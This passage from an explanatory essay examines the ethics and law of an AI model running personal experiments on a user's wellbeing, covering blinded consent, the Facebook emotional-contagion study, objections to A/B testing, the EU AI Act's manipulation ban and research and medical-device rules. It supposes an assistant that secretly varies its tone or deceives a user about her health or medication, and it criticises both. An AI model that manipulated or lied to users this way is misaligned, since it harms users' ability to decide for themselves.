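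Exact consent can change what the experiment measures. Once she knows that a coin toss may decide when the assistant is warm, she may discount every kind remark. The comparison is still fair, since she is equally suspicious on all days, but it measures how a warm tone affects a suspicious listener. If she later turns the warm tone on for good, it may work better than the trial suggested. She may consider this a minor drawback compared with the benefit of knowing what she agreed to.

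She also needs a way to change her mind. In drug trials, doctors can find out in an emergency which treatment a patient is taking. The assistant could similarly keep the schedule in a sealed file that she can open whenever she likes. Opening it would end the blinding, but she wouldn't have to argue with the assistant. After the trial, the assistant would show her what it did and ask whether she would have agreed to it had she known. If she says no, it should delete the result. Her answer wouldn't be perfect evidence, because a month of warmth from the assistant may have made her more forgiving.

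Agreeing not to know the order is also different from agreeing to be lied to. An assistant can find out which tone she prefers without lying about her health or her sister, and a general consent to blinding shouldn't cover such lies.

### Anger about experiments

The best-known dispute over hidden experiments concerns Facebook. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock described an experiment that changed what 689,003 users saw for one week in 2012. The site showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of the negative ones. The first group used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Facebook treated its data policy as consent, and many people were furious when they learned of the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether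 users had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out.

The effect was tiny, and Facebook was already using software to decide which posts people saw. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this kind of reaction, with 5,873 people. In one example, a hospital could remind doctors to follow a list of safety steps by printing it on their badges or hanging it on the wall. People had little against either plan. They objected more to randomly assigning patients to one or the other to see which worked better, even though nobody knew the answer.

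Other researchers dispute how general this is. They found that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. That may fit the Facebook case better, because hiding a friend's good news is objectionable even without an experiment. Still, if Meyer and colleagues are right, a company that gives everyone a warmer assistant without testing it will attract less criticism than one that first tests whether the warmth does any good. This would discourage the experiments most likely to reveal harm.

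A personal trial avoids some of the objections. The user gets both conditions, so nobody else receives the better one at her expense, and she is the one who learns from the result. But Facebook's users also complained that nobody had asked them, and that complaint applies just as much to an assistant that varies its tone for one person without telling her.

### What the law covers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the European Union's AI law bans, including harmful manipulation and deception. This ban has applied since February 2025, and the Commission has published guidelines that explain the law and give examples. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026.

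Article 5 of the Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. An assistant that deceived a user into not taking her heart medication might well meet these conditions. The evening chat probably wouldn't, since missing a benefit of 0.3 points a day is hard to call significant harm. A company can break the rule without meaning to, because the ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those intended to.

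The Act's preamble says that the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with explicit consent. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and leaves people free to decide. A trial comparing two tones would therefore probably be legal if the user had agreed to it in detail. A hidden trial would be harder to defend, even if it caused too little harm to fall under the ban.

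Rules on research depend largely on who runs the trial and why. The main American rule, the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A trial meant only to help one user decide how to spend her evenings normally falls outside that definition. Pooling a million such trials and publishing the results would look much more like research. But the rule mainly binds institutions that receive federal money, so a private company might still have no duty to consult an ethics board, as was the case for Facebook. A company that works with a university usually does go through an ethics review, and OpenAI and MIT jointly obtained approval for the month-long study of ChatGPT users. In the EU, data protection law applies whether or not a trial counts as research, and a company generally needs explicit consent to process health data, which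 may include a record of someone's moods.

Whether the assistant counts as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker says it is for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended to diagnose, treat or relieve a disease is a device, while software for lifestyle and wellbeing is not. The US Food and Drug Administration leaves most low-risk "general wellness" products alone. Device rules therefore usually wouldn't cover a trial of evening walks to improve someone's mood, but they probably would if the same trial were sold as a treatment for depression. Software that runs Alice's migraine trial seems to be a device under either system, and a trial that compared prescription drugs could also come under the rules for clinical trials. Companies that want to avoid these rules have a reason to market their assistants for wellbeing and not mention illness.
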